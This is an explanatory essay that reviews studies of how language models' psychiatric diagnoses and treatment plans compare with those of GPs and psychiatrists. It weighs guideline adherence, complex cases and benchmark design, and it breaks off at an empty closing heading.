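For mild depression, 48.3% of the doctors chose medication alone and another 32.5% combined it with psychotherapy. The models hardly ever did either. For severe depression, GPT-4 chose the combination every time, which fits NICE's current advice to try CBT with an antidepressant first. GPT-3.5 was less reliable, recommending psychotherapy without medication in 28% of its answers, which Levkovich and Elyoseph count as a departure from the guidelines.

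The figures on sedatives are weaker evidence for the models than they appear. French guidance allowed a sedative at the start of antidepressant treatment only for marked anxiety, agitation or insomnia, and Dumesnil and colleagues state that their vignettes didn't include such symptoms. The doctors plainly overused sedatives, but GPT-4 also added one in about a third of the answers in which it chose medication.

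Neither model's choices differed significantly with the patient's sex or job. The French GPs prescribed antidepressants less often to women, and were more likely to add psychotherapy to an antidepressant for white-collar patients. Levkovich and Elyoseph present the models' evenness as an advantage, and it may be one. But GPT-4 gave the same answer to 39 of 40 mild cases and all 40 severe ones, so its answers could hardly have differed between men and women. Those 80 answers also concern one patient with a few details changed, so they are little guide to how GPT-4 would handle other patients.

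### Whether French GPs are a fair comparison

The models and the doctors chose from slightly different options. In the original survey, 60% of GPs given a mild case said they would provide psychological support themselves. ChatGPT didn't have that option, and the comparison leaves out the GPs' answers to it, so a GP who prescribed an antidepressant and also offered regular talks is counted under medication alone. The models' options also lacked guided self-help, which NICE now puts first for less severe depression, so neither model could have given NICE's preferred answer.

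The choice of guideline matters too. The APA's 2010 guideline recommends antidepressants and psychotherapy with equal confidence for mild depression, so a GP who prescribed an antidepressant for a mild case was following it. However, about a quarter of the GPs who chose medication for mild cases didn't include an antidepressant, and most of these would have prescribed only a sedative, which no guideline discussed here supports.

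It's also doubtful that the French doctors needed a reminder about psychotherapy. In the same survey, 71.2% agreed that psychotherapy alone is effective for mild to moderate depression, but 90.9% said that the lack of reimbursement for psychologists and psychotherapists was a barrier to referral. ChatGPT may have answered based on what guidelines recommend, while the doctors answered based on what they could arrange and their patients could afford. The survey doesn't settle this. GPs' opinions about barriers didn't predict whether they combined psychotherapy with an antidepressant, but nine in ten reported the same barrier, so an association would have been hard to detect. If access is the main problem, a model that repeats the guideline won't do much to solve it.

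Other doctors come much closer to the guidelines. Hengartner, Neuner-Jehle and Senn (2021), in *Swiss GPs' preferences for antidepressant treatment in mild depression*, surveyed 178 GPs online about a 42-year-old woman with mild depression. Only 11% recommended an antidepressant, while 76% recommended watchful waiting and 40% psychotherapy (they could choose more than one option). ChatGPT would have had little room to improve on the 11% antidepressant rate.

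Among the Swiss doctors, 29% recommended an antidepressant when the patient also had anxiety, 47% when the patient had sleep problems, and 63% when the patient had both. The French patient slept badly, so 47% is probably the fairer Swiss figure to compare with the French one, which works out at roughly 60% for mild cases. That narrows the gap between the two countries considerably. ChatGPT still did better than both groups, because it kept to psychotherapy for a mildly depressed patient with poor sleep. The Swiss figures probably make GPs in general look better than they are, since Hengartner and colleagues recruited mostly from research and teaching networks and only a little over 20% of those invited took part.

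The claim that models follow guidelines more closely than non-specialists therefore holds for mild depression, at least against these two groups of doctors and by NICE's standard. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which doctors the models are compared with.

### A hundred textbook cases

This argument is easiest to make for depression, because the guidelines are clear and the first step is usually simple. Two other studies covered a wider range of illnesses.

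In 2023, Russell Franco D'Souza and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the vignettes and questions from a textbook, *100 Cases in Psychiatry*. Two experienced psychiatrists graded its replies against the book's answers. GPT-3.5 got an A for 61 cases, a B for 31 and a C for eight. It got no Ds, the grade for an unacceptable reply. It did best on strategies for managing the illness, ahead of diagnosis, according to *ChatGPT produces accurate psychiatric diagnoses from case vignettes, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025).

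This is a good result for a model that was weak even by the standards of late 2023. But Hedrih points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the book was in the training data. If it was, GPT-3.5 may partly have been recalling the answers. *Applications of large language models in psychiatry* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the study also had no human comparison group. The study therefore can't show how a GP or a trainee would have scored. And an A means only that the reply resembled the book's answer. That answer is likely to overlap with NICE's advice, but an A doesn't show that the reply followed it.

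### Four models and Australian professionals

Levkovich (2025), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with earlier survey responses from 1,536 Australian GPs, psychiatrists and clinical psychologists. The six vignettes covered depression, depression with suicidal thoughts, early schizophrenia, chronic schizophrenia, social phobia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Levkovich dates the tests to May 2024 but names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, both released later that year, so it's unclear which versions gave the answers.

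The models recognised depression, social phobia and PTSD every time, slightly more often than the professionals did. They also recommended more kinds of help. For depression, three of the four models suggested a counsellor in every answer, and Claude did so in 80% of its answers. Only 49% of psychiatrists suggested one. GPT-4 recommended an antidepressant every time. Levkovich found that the professionals' choices were more targeted.

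Suggesting a broad range of options like this can raise a plan's guideline score without improving the plan. A model that suggests a GP, a counsellor, a telephone helpline, a psychiatrist, exercise and CBT will satisfy many of the checklist items, but the clinician still has to decide which to arrange first.

GPT-4 did worse on schizophrenia. It named the condition in 55% of its answers on the early case and 67% on the chronic one, while the professionals named it in about 95% on the chronic case. The scoring may partly explain this. Levkovich counted an answer as correct if it contained "schizophrenia" or "psychosis", so "psychotic disorder" would have been marked wrong unless the manual check caught it.

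The treatment figures for schizophrenia are harder to trust. Levkovich reports that 94–99% of professionals recommended antidepressants for chronic schizophrenia, which would be bizarre, so the figure probably refers to antipsychotics. If the figures for early schizophrenia are mislabelled in the same way, Claude recommended the standard drug treatment in only 30% of its answers and Gemini in 50%, which would be a serious failure. If those figures do refer to antidepressants, they show sensible restraint. They shouldn't count for or against the models until somebody checks the original data.

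### Schizophrenia that has resisted treatment

Unlike these studies, Zaouali and Anes's study of GPT-4 on treatment-resistant schizophrenia graded whole plans against NICE and APA guidelines. They wrote five detailed vignettes of common presentations, using typical treatment histories and the criteria in the DSM-5 (the APA's diagnostic manual). For each, they asked GPT-4 for diagnostic considerations, treatment options and management strategies. Two senior psychiatrists independently compared the answers with the APA, NICE and World Federation guidelines, looking for agreement, clinical nuance, omissions and inaccuracies.

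Zaouali and Anes found a high degree of agreement. GPT-4 correctly identified the criteria for treatment resistance, recommended starting clozapine and monitoring its side effects, emphasised psychosocial treatment, and suggested adding another treatment to clozapine when necessary. But some answers were vague about how to increase the dose, and GPT-4 didn't consistently cover non-drug treatment in depth. They concluded that GPT-4 could supplement a clinician's judgement but shouldn't replace it.

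This supports the favourable view on the largest decision in the plan. A doctor unsure what to do after two antipsychotics have failed would learn that clozapine comes next and that it needs monitoring. But the plan still has important gaps. Prescribers start clozapine at a low dose and raise it gradually because a rapid increase can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure, so the patient's safety depends on the schedule that "start clozapine" leaves out. "Psychosocial support" is also much vaguer than the CBT and family intervention that NICE asks for.

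The study appeared as an abstract and gives no scores, so readers can't tell how many plans lacked a dosing schedule or how closely the two psychiatrists agreed. Five cases are too few to rule out frequent serious errors.

### Two cases of mixed mania

Zaouali and Anes gave GPT-4 and a senior psychiatrist two cases of mixed mania, in which a person has manic and depressive symptoms at the same time. Two psychiatrists independently assessed both sets of answers. The psychiatrist diagnosed both cases correctly, and GPT-4 diagnosed one correctly. Guideline adherence was 65% for GPT-4 and 95% for the psychiatrist. Agreement between the two was moderate (kappa 0.56).

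GPT-4 suggested first-line mood stabilisers but paid too little attention to the depressive symptoms, and its non-drug advice was general. Zaouali and Anes don't name the guidelines or explain how they calculated the percentages. They also don't score the two cases separately, so the wrong diagnosis could account for most of the gap. For example, if GPT-4 scored 90% on the patient it diagnosed correctly and 40% on the other, the average would be 65%.

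The result comes from only two cases, but it is a useful check on the studies of depression because the human here was a specialist and did better than the model. People who think models are good enough to help can accept this, since they mostly mean help for doctors without psychiatric training. But those doctors are also less likely to notice when the model has misdiagnosed the patient and planned treatment for the wrong illness.

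### Tidy cases

In most of these tests, the diagnosis was plain from the vignette. The French GPs' patient already had a diagnosis. Zaouali and Anes built their schizophrenia cases from diagnostic criteria and typical histories, so GPT-4 only had to recognise a standard case and recall the standard treatment. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review, finds that ChatGPT usually matches or beats practitioners at deciding whether a patient has a particular disorder, but does less well at estimating severity or diagnosing patients with very mixed symptoms. The review adds that most real patients have several conditions or overlapping symptoms.

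Severity matters particularly in depression because it determines which of NICE's two treatment lists applies. Levkovich and Elyoseph deliberately specified it in the vignette. A model that always picks the right treatment for "mild" and "severe" depression could still choose badly if it had to work out the severity itself.

Publication bias may also favour the models. Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, reviewed 41 studies and found mostly positive results, but they suspect that disappointing results are less likely to be published. Only 13 of the 41 studies compared a model with clinicians' assessments using data from real patients.

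### The reply that newer models are stronger

Defenders of the models can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are years old and that their successors are much more capable. In Levkovich and Elyoseph's test, the share of severe cases that got the recommended combination had already risen from 72% with GPT-3.5 to 100% with GPT-4. Lokadjaja and colleagues also describe a study in which GPT-4 Turbo, with extra guidance in its prompt, outperformed community clinicians on vignettes of bipolar depression.

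Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating chatbots in psychiatry*, tested 27 chatbots on 160 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's psychiatry licensing exams. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, did best and scored well above the pass mark. This is good evidence that models' psychiatric knowledge has improved. It's weaker evidence about their management plans, because an exam question lists the possible answers, whereas a model writing a plan has to include any blood test the patient needs without being prompted.

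Progress has also been uneven. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on Levkovich's chronic schizophrenia case, and the much newer GPT-5.5 Instant still made some major safety errors in Xiao and colleagues' test.

The largest comparison of newer models with doctors is a Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026). It tested five models in July and August 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians scored the answers without being told who or what had written them. The doctors' answers averaged 2.86 out of 5 for alignment with guidelines, and the models' averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also left out less of the critical information, and their advice carried less risk of harm.

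The doctors and the models worked under different conditions. Just over half of the 51 doctors had less than a year's experience. They wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words long. The researchers told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines where appropriate, and the models' median answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. Longer answers have more room to include what a guideline recommends, although the graders didn't find that they contained more irrelevant material. The graders also agreed only weakly with each other, with weighted kappas of at most 0.55 and sometimes around zero.

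For psychiatry, the bigger problem is that only 46 of the 507 cases behind the newer models' lead concerned mental health. The rest covered other areas, such as surgery, childbirth and newborn care. Mwaniki and colleagues don't report the mental health cases separately because there were too few for a reliable comparison.

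## The view that the plans become unsafe as cases grow complex

On this view, language models can handle ordinary depression well and still write unsafe plans for complex cases, and a high average score mainly shows that most of the cases were easy. Suppose that 90 of a clinic's 100 patients have straightforward problems, and that a model writes sound plans for 95% of them but for only half of the other ten. Its overall score is about 90%, yet roughly half of its bad plans are for those ten patients. They are likely to have several illnesses, take several drugs or have a history of suicide attempts, so a bad plan can do them the most harm. They are also the patients a GP is most likely to want advice about.

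### Three patients who couldn't sleep

An early test of this argument used the July 2023 version of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT is not ready yet for use in providing mental health assessment and interventions*, Dergaa, Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues (2024) invented three patients who had all struggled to fall asleep and woken often in the night for two weeks. The researchers told ChatGPT to act as a psychiatric professional, assess each patient and then offer a treatment plan.

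Patient A was a 22-year-old student with a national exam in ten days. ChatGPT attributed his insomnia to stress and suggested better sleep habits, relaxation, stress management and CBT for insomnia. When asked about medication, it replied that drugs aren't usually the first treatment and that he should see a professional if the problem persisted. The researchers judged this fairly appropriate, though not very specific.

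Patient B was a 58-year-old woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease. She was tired, felt worthless and was making mistakes at work. ChatGPT gave her much the same plan as the student, plus a medical check and advice to control her lupus. It mentioned that she might need a sleep aid or an antidepressant, but never raised the possibility that she was depressed. She had blamed her tiredness on poor sleep and her feelings of worthlessness on her work, and ChatGPT accepted both explanations. A clinician would also have considered her lupus treatment, since steroids can disturb sleep and mood.

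Patient C was 23 and had given birth to her first child a month earlier, after a long and traumatic labour. She slept badly even when the baby slept, had lost her appetite, felt unable to care for him and was scared of harming him. A cousin had died by suicide. This history strongly suggests postpartum depression, possibly as part of bipolar disorder, but ChatGPT named neither condition. Its plan started with sleep habits and lifestyle changes, and also included changes to breastfeeding routines, psychological and social support, better nutrition and a safety assessment. When asked to prescribe, it declined and told her to consult a doctor.

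Dergaa and colleagues called the advice for patients B and C "inappropriate, even dangerous". The danger they describe comes mostly from what the plans left out or put in the wrong order. Missing depression in patient B could mean missing a risk of suicide, and beginning patient C's plan with sleep habits could delay help for her and the baby. A grader using a checklist would probably still give ChatGPT a point for including the safety assessment, even though it belonged at the top of the plan.

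The study had only three cases, no scores and no human comparison, and two of its authors sat on the panel that judged the answers. The cases also differed in more than complexity. The student's vignette included the likely cause of his insomnia, while the two women's vignettes presented a probable depression as a sleep problem.

### The questions ChatGPT didn't ask

ChatGPT wrote all three plans without asking any questions first, so each was partly a guess. A clinician would have asked the student about caffeine, alcohol and his usual bedtime, and asked patient C about suicidal thoughts, past manic episodes and what she feared she might do to the baby. Her answers could change the whole plan, because some new mothers have frightening thoughts of harm that they would never act on, while others are psychotic and need emergency care.

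Dergaa and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that ChatGPT lacks the capacity to ask for clarification. They requested an assessment and a plan but never told it to ask questions first, and their follow-up messages asked for more advice without supplying any missing facts. But a busy GP may well use it the same way, so it matters what a model does when nobody tells it to ask. Dergaa and colleagues also describe an earlier case study of schizophrenia, in which the user had to ask how to assess the patient, then which tests to order, then which other tests, before ChatGPT gave a full answer. Unlike a psychiatrist, the non-specialists who most need help might not know to keep asking.

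Newer models can still fail to ask about critical topics, even when instructed to take a full history. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, interview simulated patients in 127 scenarios. The patients revealed important facts only if the model built some trust and asked about the right things. It missed at least one critical topic in 96.9% of the interviews. After the researchers trained it on thousands of simulated patients, the figure fell to 60.6%. The measure is strict, since one gap in a long list counts as a failure, and nobody measured how often psychiatrists would leave such a gap.

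### PsychiatryBench

Fouda and colleagues tested 15 models on far more material. Their benchmark, PsychiatryBench, draws on 13 textbooks and casebooks, including *100 Cases in Psychiatry*, the book on which GPT-3.5 earned good grades in 2023. Its eleven tasks are diagnosis, treatment, treatment follow-up, management plans, clinical approach (how to investigate a case), classification of disorders, definitions of psychiatric terms, linked questions about one patient, multiple-choice questions, matching questions and mock exams.

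The total of 5,188 items is slightly too high because it counts the matching questions twice, once as 277 sets and again as 1,037 separate questions. Only 622 items concern treatment, follow-up or management plans. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the 15 models tested, scored these and the other written answers from 0 to 100 for similarity to the textbook's answers.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Follow-up | Management plan |
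|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 89.9 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5, medium thinking | 88.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.6 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.8 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 82.7 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
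| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 85.0 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.6 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| MedGemma | 79.4 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.1 | 77.4 | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| GPT-oss | 70.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| **Mean** | 83.6 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 82.8 |

("Thinking" versions work through a problem at length before answering.)

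Fouda and colleagues say they found substantial gaps in safety and consistency, particularly in follow-up and management. The scores support this only for some of the weaker models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost 17 points lower on follow-up than on diagnosis, and Llama almost nine points lower. But GPT-5 and both versions of Sonnet 4.5 did about as well on follow-up and management as on diagnosis. Follow-up has only 27 items, so one completely wrong answer lowers a model's score by nearly four points.

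The results of the classification task, where a case can have more than one correct label, are a better sign of trouble with complex patients. No model named exactly the right set of specific disorders in more than 45% of cases.

PsychiatryBench can't show whether plans become unsafe in the cases where mistakes do most harm. It concentrates on adult outpatients and largely leaves out emergencies such as acute mania, delirium and imminent suicide risk. Fouda and colleagues warn that it may overstate how reliable models would be in a crisis. It also scores answers by their similarity to a textbook answer, which doesn't measure safety.

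### Eight studies of clinical decisions

The December 2025 scoping review, *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, found eight studies in which ChatGPT supported clinical decisions. ChatGPT's recommendations generally agreed with guidelines for particular conditions. It followed depression guidelines more closely than the French GPs it was compared with, and did about as well as health professionals at planning how patients could come off benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives.

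The review adds that ChatGPT's advice gets worse in complex cases and is sometimes harmful. This gives the critics little independent support, because the results section cites only the study by Dergaa and colleagues for it, and the discussion adds only one study of nursing care plans. The favourable findings also have a narrow base, because Levkovich is an author of three of the eight studies. Most of the review's evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the review includes no formal assessment of the studies' quality.

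### Why scores fall on harder cases

Missing facts do not seem to be the whole problem, because treatment plans often fell short even when the model could interview the patient. Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 psychiatrists play the patients in 60 scenarios, while 15 others graded the transcripts without knowing which version of the model had conducted the interview. The trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview, and the untrained version took eight. Graders rated the trained version's list of possible diagnoses favourably in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the untrained version. The share of interviews with comprehensive and appropriate treatment rose less, from 26.7% to 46.7%.

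Asking more questions was therefore associated with better plans, but more than half of the plans still fell short. Most of these probably left something out, since graders found an inappropriate treatment in only 11.7% of the trained model's interviews. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the plans fell short because a small model contains too little knowledge about treatment and because psychiatrists disagree about which treatment is right. On the 127 simulated scenarios, the trained model's automated score still fell from 0.65 out of 1 on the easiest to 0.51 on the hardest. The untrained model scored only 0.34 on the easiest, so the choice of model affected the score more than the difficulty of the case did.

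*MentalBench* (2026) separates missing facts from weak reasoning more cleanly, though only for diagnosis. In some of its 24,750 synthetic cases, two disorders fit the symptoms and the fact that would decide between them is missing, so the right answer is to name both. In others, that fact is present and only one diagnosis is right. For example, to tell schizoaffective disorder from major depression, a clinician needs to know whether the psychotic symptoms have continued on their own for at least two weeks. Models did well when the case was written like an orderly medical chart and considerably worse when patients described their symptoms in fragments. They also had trouble judging whether the evidence pointed to one disorder or left two open, a judgment needed to decide when to ask another question.

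Gaps in a model's psychiatric knowledge are not always larger for more serious illnesses. In *MHGraphBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 66.7% on items about schizophrenia but only 45.7% on those about anxiety disorder. A GP who relied on the model for anxiety but not for schizophrenia would have been using it where it was less accurate, at least on that test.

A model can lose marks for a plan that another psychiatrist would have accepted, because experts sometimes disagree. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight US experts rate the possible answers to 57 questions about documentation and triage, such as whether to admit someone against their will. The experts' agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to good. The researchers wrote these questions to be ambiguous, so the result doesn't show that experts disagree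 about most hard cases. Their treatment questions each had one answer, which a second clinician had checked. Disagreement among experts doesn't excuse the plan for patient C, because few psychiatrists would argue against considering postpartum depression.

*Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* reports that models' scores fell from 81.2% on simple cases to 52.3% on complex ones, but notes that doctors' diagnostic accuracy also declines with complexity. The critics' case would be much stronger if models declined faster than the clinicians who would otherwise write the plans. Hardly anyone has tested this on psychiatric plans, and Zaouali and Anes's two cases of mixed mania are too few to settle the question.

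### The newest models tested

The best evidence for the critics comes from the newest models in these studies. Xiao and colleagues divided their 90 questions about late-life depression equally into low, moderate and high risk. The high-risk questions all described someone who needed immediate emergency or crisis assessment.

| Clinically acceptable answers | High-risk questions | All other questions |
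|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash) | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 36.7% | 71.7% |

Missing facts and disagreement among experts are poor explanations for these drops, because Xiao and colleagues had already removed questions that were ambiguous, depended on unavailable examination findings or had no stable expert answer. It is more likely that the models handled dangerous situations badly, although an acceptable answer to a high-risk question may also have to contain more. The questions were written from the point of view of patients and carers, so a model might do better with a clinician's fuller description. GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash are built for quick answers and aren't their developers' strongest models, but a GP with ten minutes per patient might well use models like these.

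## The view that guideline adherence is the wrong test

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat a plan that matches the guideline as a good plan, as both of these views mostly do. They argue that psychiatrists often disagree about treatment, so any answer key reflects only some of their opinions. Guidelines also go out of date and differ between countries, and the trials behind them left out many of the patients doctors see. A doctor with a good reason to depart from a guideline can therefore give better care than one who follows it, and a grader who only counts matches would mark that doctor down.

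### Disagreement among psychiatrists

In *Management of common mental disorders should take place in primary health*, psychiatrists in Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Cuba read the same vignette of depression. Of the 130 who answered the treatment questions, 63 recommended psychiatric treatment and 67 didn't. The four countries didn't differ significantly, so much of the disagreement was between psychiatrists in the same country. The split overstates their disagreement, because 114 of the 130 thought a primary care doctor could treat the patient. But a grader who required a referral to a psychiatrist would have failed about half of them.

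The psychiatrists in *Depressive Symptoms and Epistemological Approaches* agreed on offering psychotherapy for depression but disagreed about medication. Some followed the guidelines and prescribed at the first appointment if the depression was moderate, but the brief psychodynamic approach rules out prescribing during its first four sessions, which are for exploring the problem. Doctors outside psychiatry also disagree about medication. Of the 57 family doctors and geriatricians in *Is ageism among prescribers an influential factor in the management of depression*, 28% agreed with starting an antidepressant for an older patient and 17% had no opinion.

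Psychiatrists don't always agree on the diagnosis, and the rest of the plan depends on it. Two psychiatrists labelled the clinical notes for *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of whether models seek more information before diagnosing. When at least one of them diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92.4% of cases, compared with 69.3% for paranoid schizophrenia. Most of their disagreements were about whether a note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third psychiatrist resolved them.

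Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists to find out why their ratings of AI answers differed so much. One cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone, another about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed about as much on hallucinations as on suicidal thoughts, and least on ADHD, though the difference was modest (an average deviation of about 0.60 points against 0.46 on a five-point scale). Jafari and colleagues conclude that hiring more graders wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each psychiatrist applied a coherent standard and the standards conflict. Longer training might have brought the scores closer together, but possibly without changing what any of the psychiatrists thought.

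### Guidelines from another year or another country

A model's score also depends on the edition it is marked against. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) measured this across medicine with seven of Google's Gemini Flash and Flash Lite models. They drew their cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with separate US and international editions. Where the editions differed, they wrote 731 paired cases and told the model which region the patient was in. The models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. On the international versions, the models sometimes used local terms, such as a "999" transfer, but still applied American criteria.

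The researchers also wrote 630 cases based on recent changes to the US edition. Without a web search or the updated text, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of them and often gave the old advice instead.

Opponents of adherence scoring can point out that a model's grade would change if the publisher revised a page of the guideline, even if every plan stayed the same. But these results also support adherence scoring. By marking the models against a guideline, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that a British patient could get American advice, which may be a real problem.

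### Patients the trials left out

Trials need patients whose results are easy to interpret, so antidepressant trials have commonly excluded people who are suicidal or misuse alcohol. Guideline committees then have to use judgement to extend the results to those people. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly against using guidelines as the correct answer in tests of medical AI. They say that guidelines have to be simple enough for people to write and use, so guidelines handle unusual patients badly and rarely explain how to undo an earlier treatment.

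Their main example, from a published case report, is an 87-year-old woman with heart disease. She took diltiazem, a heart drug that had made her legs swell, and furosemide, a diuretic for the swelling that had worsened her low potassium. She often missed doses. She improved after her doctor replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and reduced the number of pills. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, produced a plan that it described as "guideline-directed", which raised the furosemide and added more drugs.

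Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case to make their point, and it isn't psychiatric, but the same thing can easily happen in psychiatry. For example, a doctor may add a second drug to treat stiffness caused by an antipsychotic when a lower dose of the antipsychotic would have been enough.

Kaul and Khurshid also cite large studies in which doctors' care matched guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Ignorance or outdated training probably explains some of the gap. But another study they cite found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, presumably the patients they care about most. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that these doctors take a more personal approach, but doctors may also be less objective about their families.

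Replacing the guideline with a panel of experts may not help much. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI built from clinicians' marking criteria, and traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or a similar document. They would rather judge models by what happens to patients, for instance by having models predict the results of completed trials. Of 789 published evaluations that involved treatment, 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion instead. Predicting trial results would show whether a model can identify which treatments work on average, but not whether it would include a necessary blood test in a management plan.

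### An audit of 41 models without an answer key

In *Curbside Chatbots*, their November 2026 audit, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues recorded what models recommend without using an answer key. They mostly didn't judge whether the recommendations were right, because experts disagree about many mental health treatments.

They wrote 19 vignettes. Seventeen described a condition: depression, generalised anxiety, panic disorder, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), PTSD, insomnia, adult ADHD, autism, bipolar disorder, first-episode schizophrenia, alcohol use disorder, three eating disorders and two personality disorders. The other two described people who probably needed no treatment, one grieving for a spouse who had died three weeks earlier and one stressed by a new job.

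Each vignette had three versions with roughly the same clinical content. The clinician's version read like a line from a medical chart. In the caregiver's version, a relative described the patient in plain English. In the patient's version, the patient typed hurriedly, with misspellings. One of five questions followed each version. The first asked what the model would recommend. The other four asked whether it would recommend any medications, any form of therapy, any procedures (such as brain stimulation), or any apps or digital tools.

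The researchers sent each of the 285 prompts three times to each of 41 models from eight developers, and collected 35,055 responses. GPT-5.6 Luna listed every treatment or resource in each response and classified the model's stance towards it. It agreed with human coders on whether a response advised against a treatment about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers counted a neutral mention as a recommendation, because someone who asks for options may well read it that way.

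In a separate task, 29 of the models rated complete lists of options for the same patients: 139 medications, 69 psychotherapies, 34 procedures and 101 digital tools. They rated how suitable each option was as an initial or main treatment, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (among the first to consider).

The models' responses agreed more on therapy than on drugs, much like those of the psychiatrists interviewed about depression. For a typical condition, the most popular psychotherapy appeared in 84% of the relevant responses, and the most popular drug in 60%. Few responses named a guideline body. NICE and "APA" each appeared in about 3% of responses, and some mentions of "APA" may have meant the American Psychological Association. The US Food and Drug Administration appeared in 20%. The researchers used American accounts and didn't name a country, so British users might see something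 different.

### How the advice changed with the asker

The models told caregivers and patients to consult a professional in 95% of responses, and told clinicians to do so in 66%. That difference is sensible, since clinicians are already professionals, but the treatments also changed depending on who was asking.

The clearest example is lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. On the open question, the models recommended it in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it all three times to the clinician and never to the patient. When responses mentioned the drug, those to clinicians were much more likely to include a dose, while those to patients and caregivers usually included a reminder that they would need a prescriber.

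The comparison is flawed because the clinician's version always named the condition, while most of the other versions only described symptoms, so some models might have failed to identify the disorder. This explains little for lisdexamfetamine, because the models recommended it in 79% of responses to patients who asked specifically about medication. The 20 rated models that never mentioned it to patients on the open question also gave it an average rating of +2.2 for those same patients, so they evidently associated the drug with the condition.

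It is hard to say whether an AI-written plan should mention stimulants to a patient who reports binge eating. A patient who never hears of a drug can't ask about it, but stimulants carry significant risks in anorexia, bulimia and bipolar disorder, and the patient's own account may not rule out those conditions. NICE and the APA write mainly for clinicians, so a checklist drawn from their guidelines wouldn't settle how much to tell a patient.

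### Options the models rated below zero

The models generally gave higher ratings to the treatments they recommended more often, but there were more exceptions when the question named a type of treatment. Of the 777 options that appeared in at least 5% of responses to those questions, counting an option once for each condition, 136 had an average rating below zero, and 73 of those were procedures. On the open question, only eight of 239 options had an average rating below zero. A model could answer "no" when asked about procedures, but it often suggested something.

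Most of this apparent contradiction disappears when the responses are read in full. The models rated aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, at −0.3 as a first treatment for OCD, and risperidone at −0.4. Of the 293 responses that mentioned either drug for OCD, 291 suggested adding it after a partial response or in similar circumstances. Of the 541 that mentioned a benzodiazepine for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it isn't a first choice. Deep brain stimulation for OCD had an average rating of −1.8, and 382 of 408 responses reserved it for illness that had resisted other treatment. A grader who searches plans for drug names would miss these conditions and could mark good advice as an error.

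The results for clozapine are less reassuring. It appeared in 7% of open-question responses about first-episode schizophrenia, with an average rating of −0.4. The patient had fallen ill three weeks earlier and was now stable, so he couldn't have completed the two drug trials that NICE requires first. Advising him to start clozapine now was wrong under both NICE's and the APA's criteria, though mentioning it as a later possibility was correct. Flathers and colleagues didn't search the clozapine responses for conditions on its use, so their figures don't show how many responses were of each kind.

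### Why some standard is still necessary

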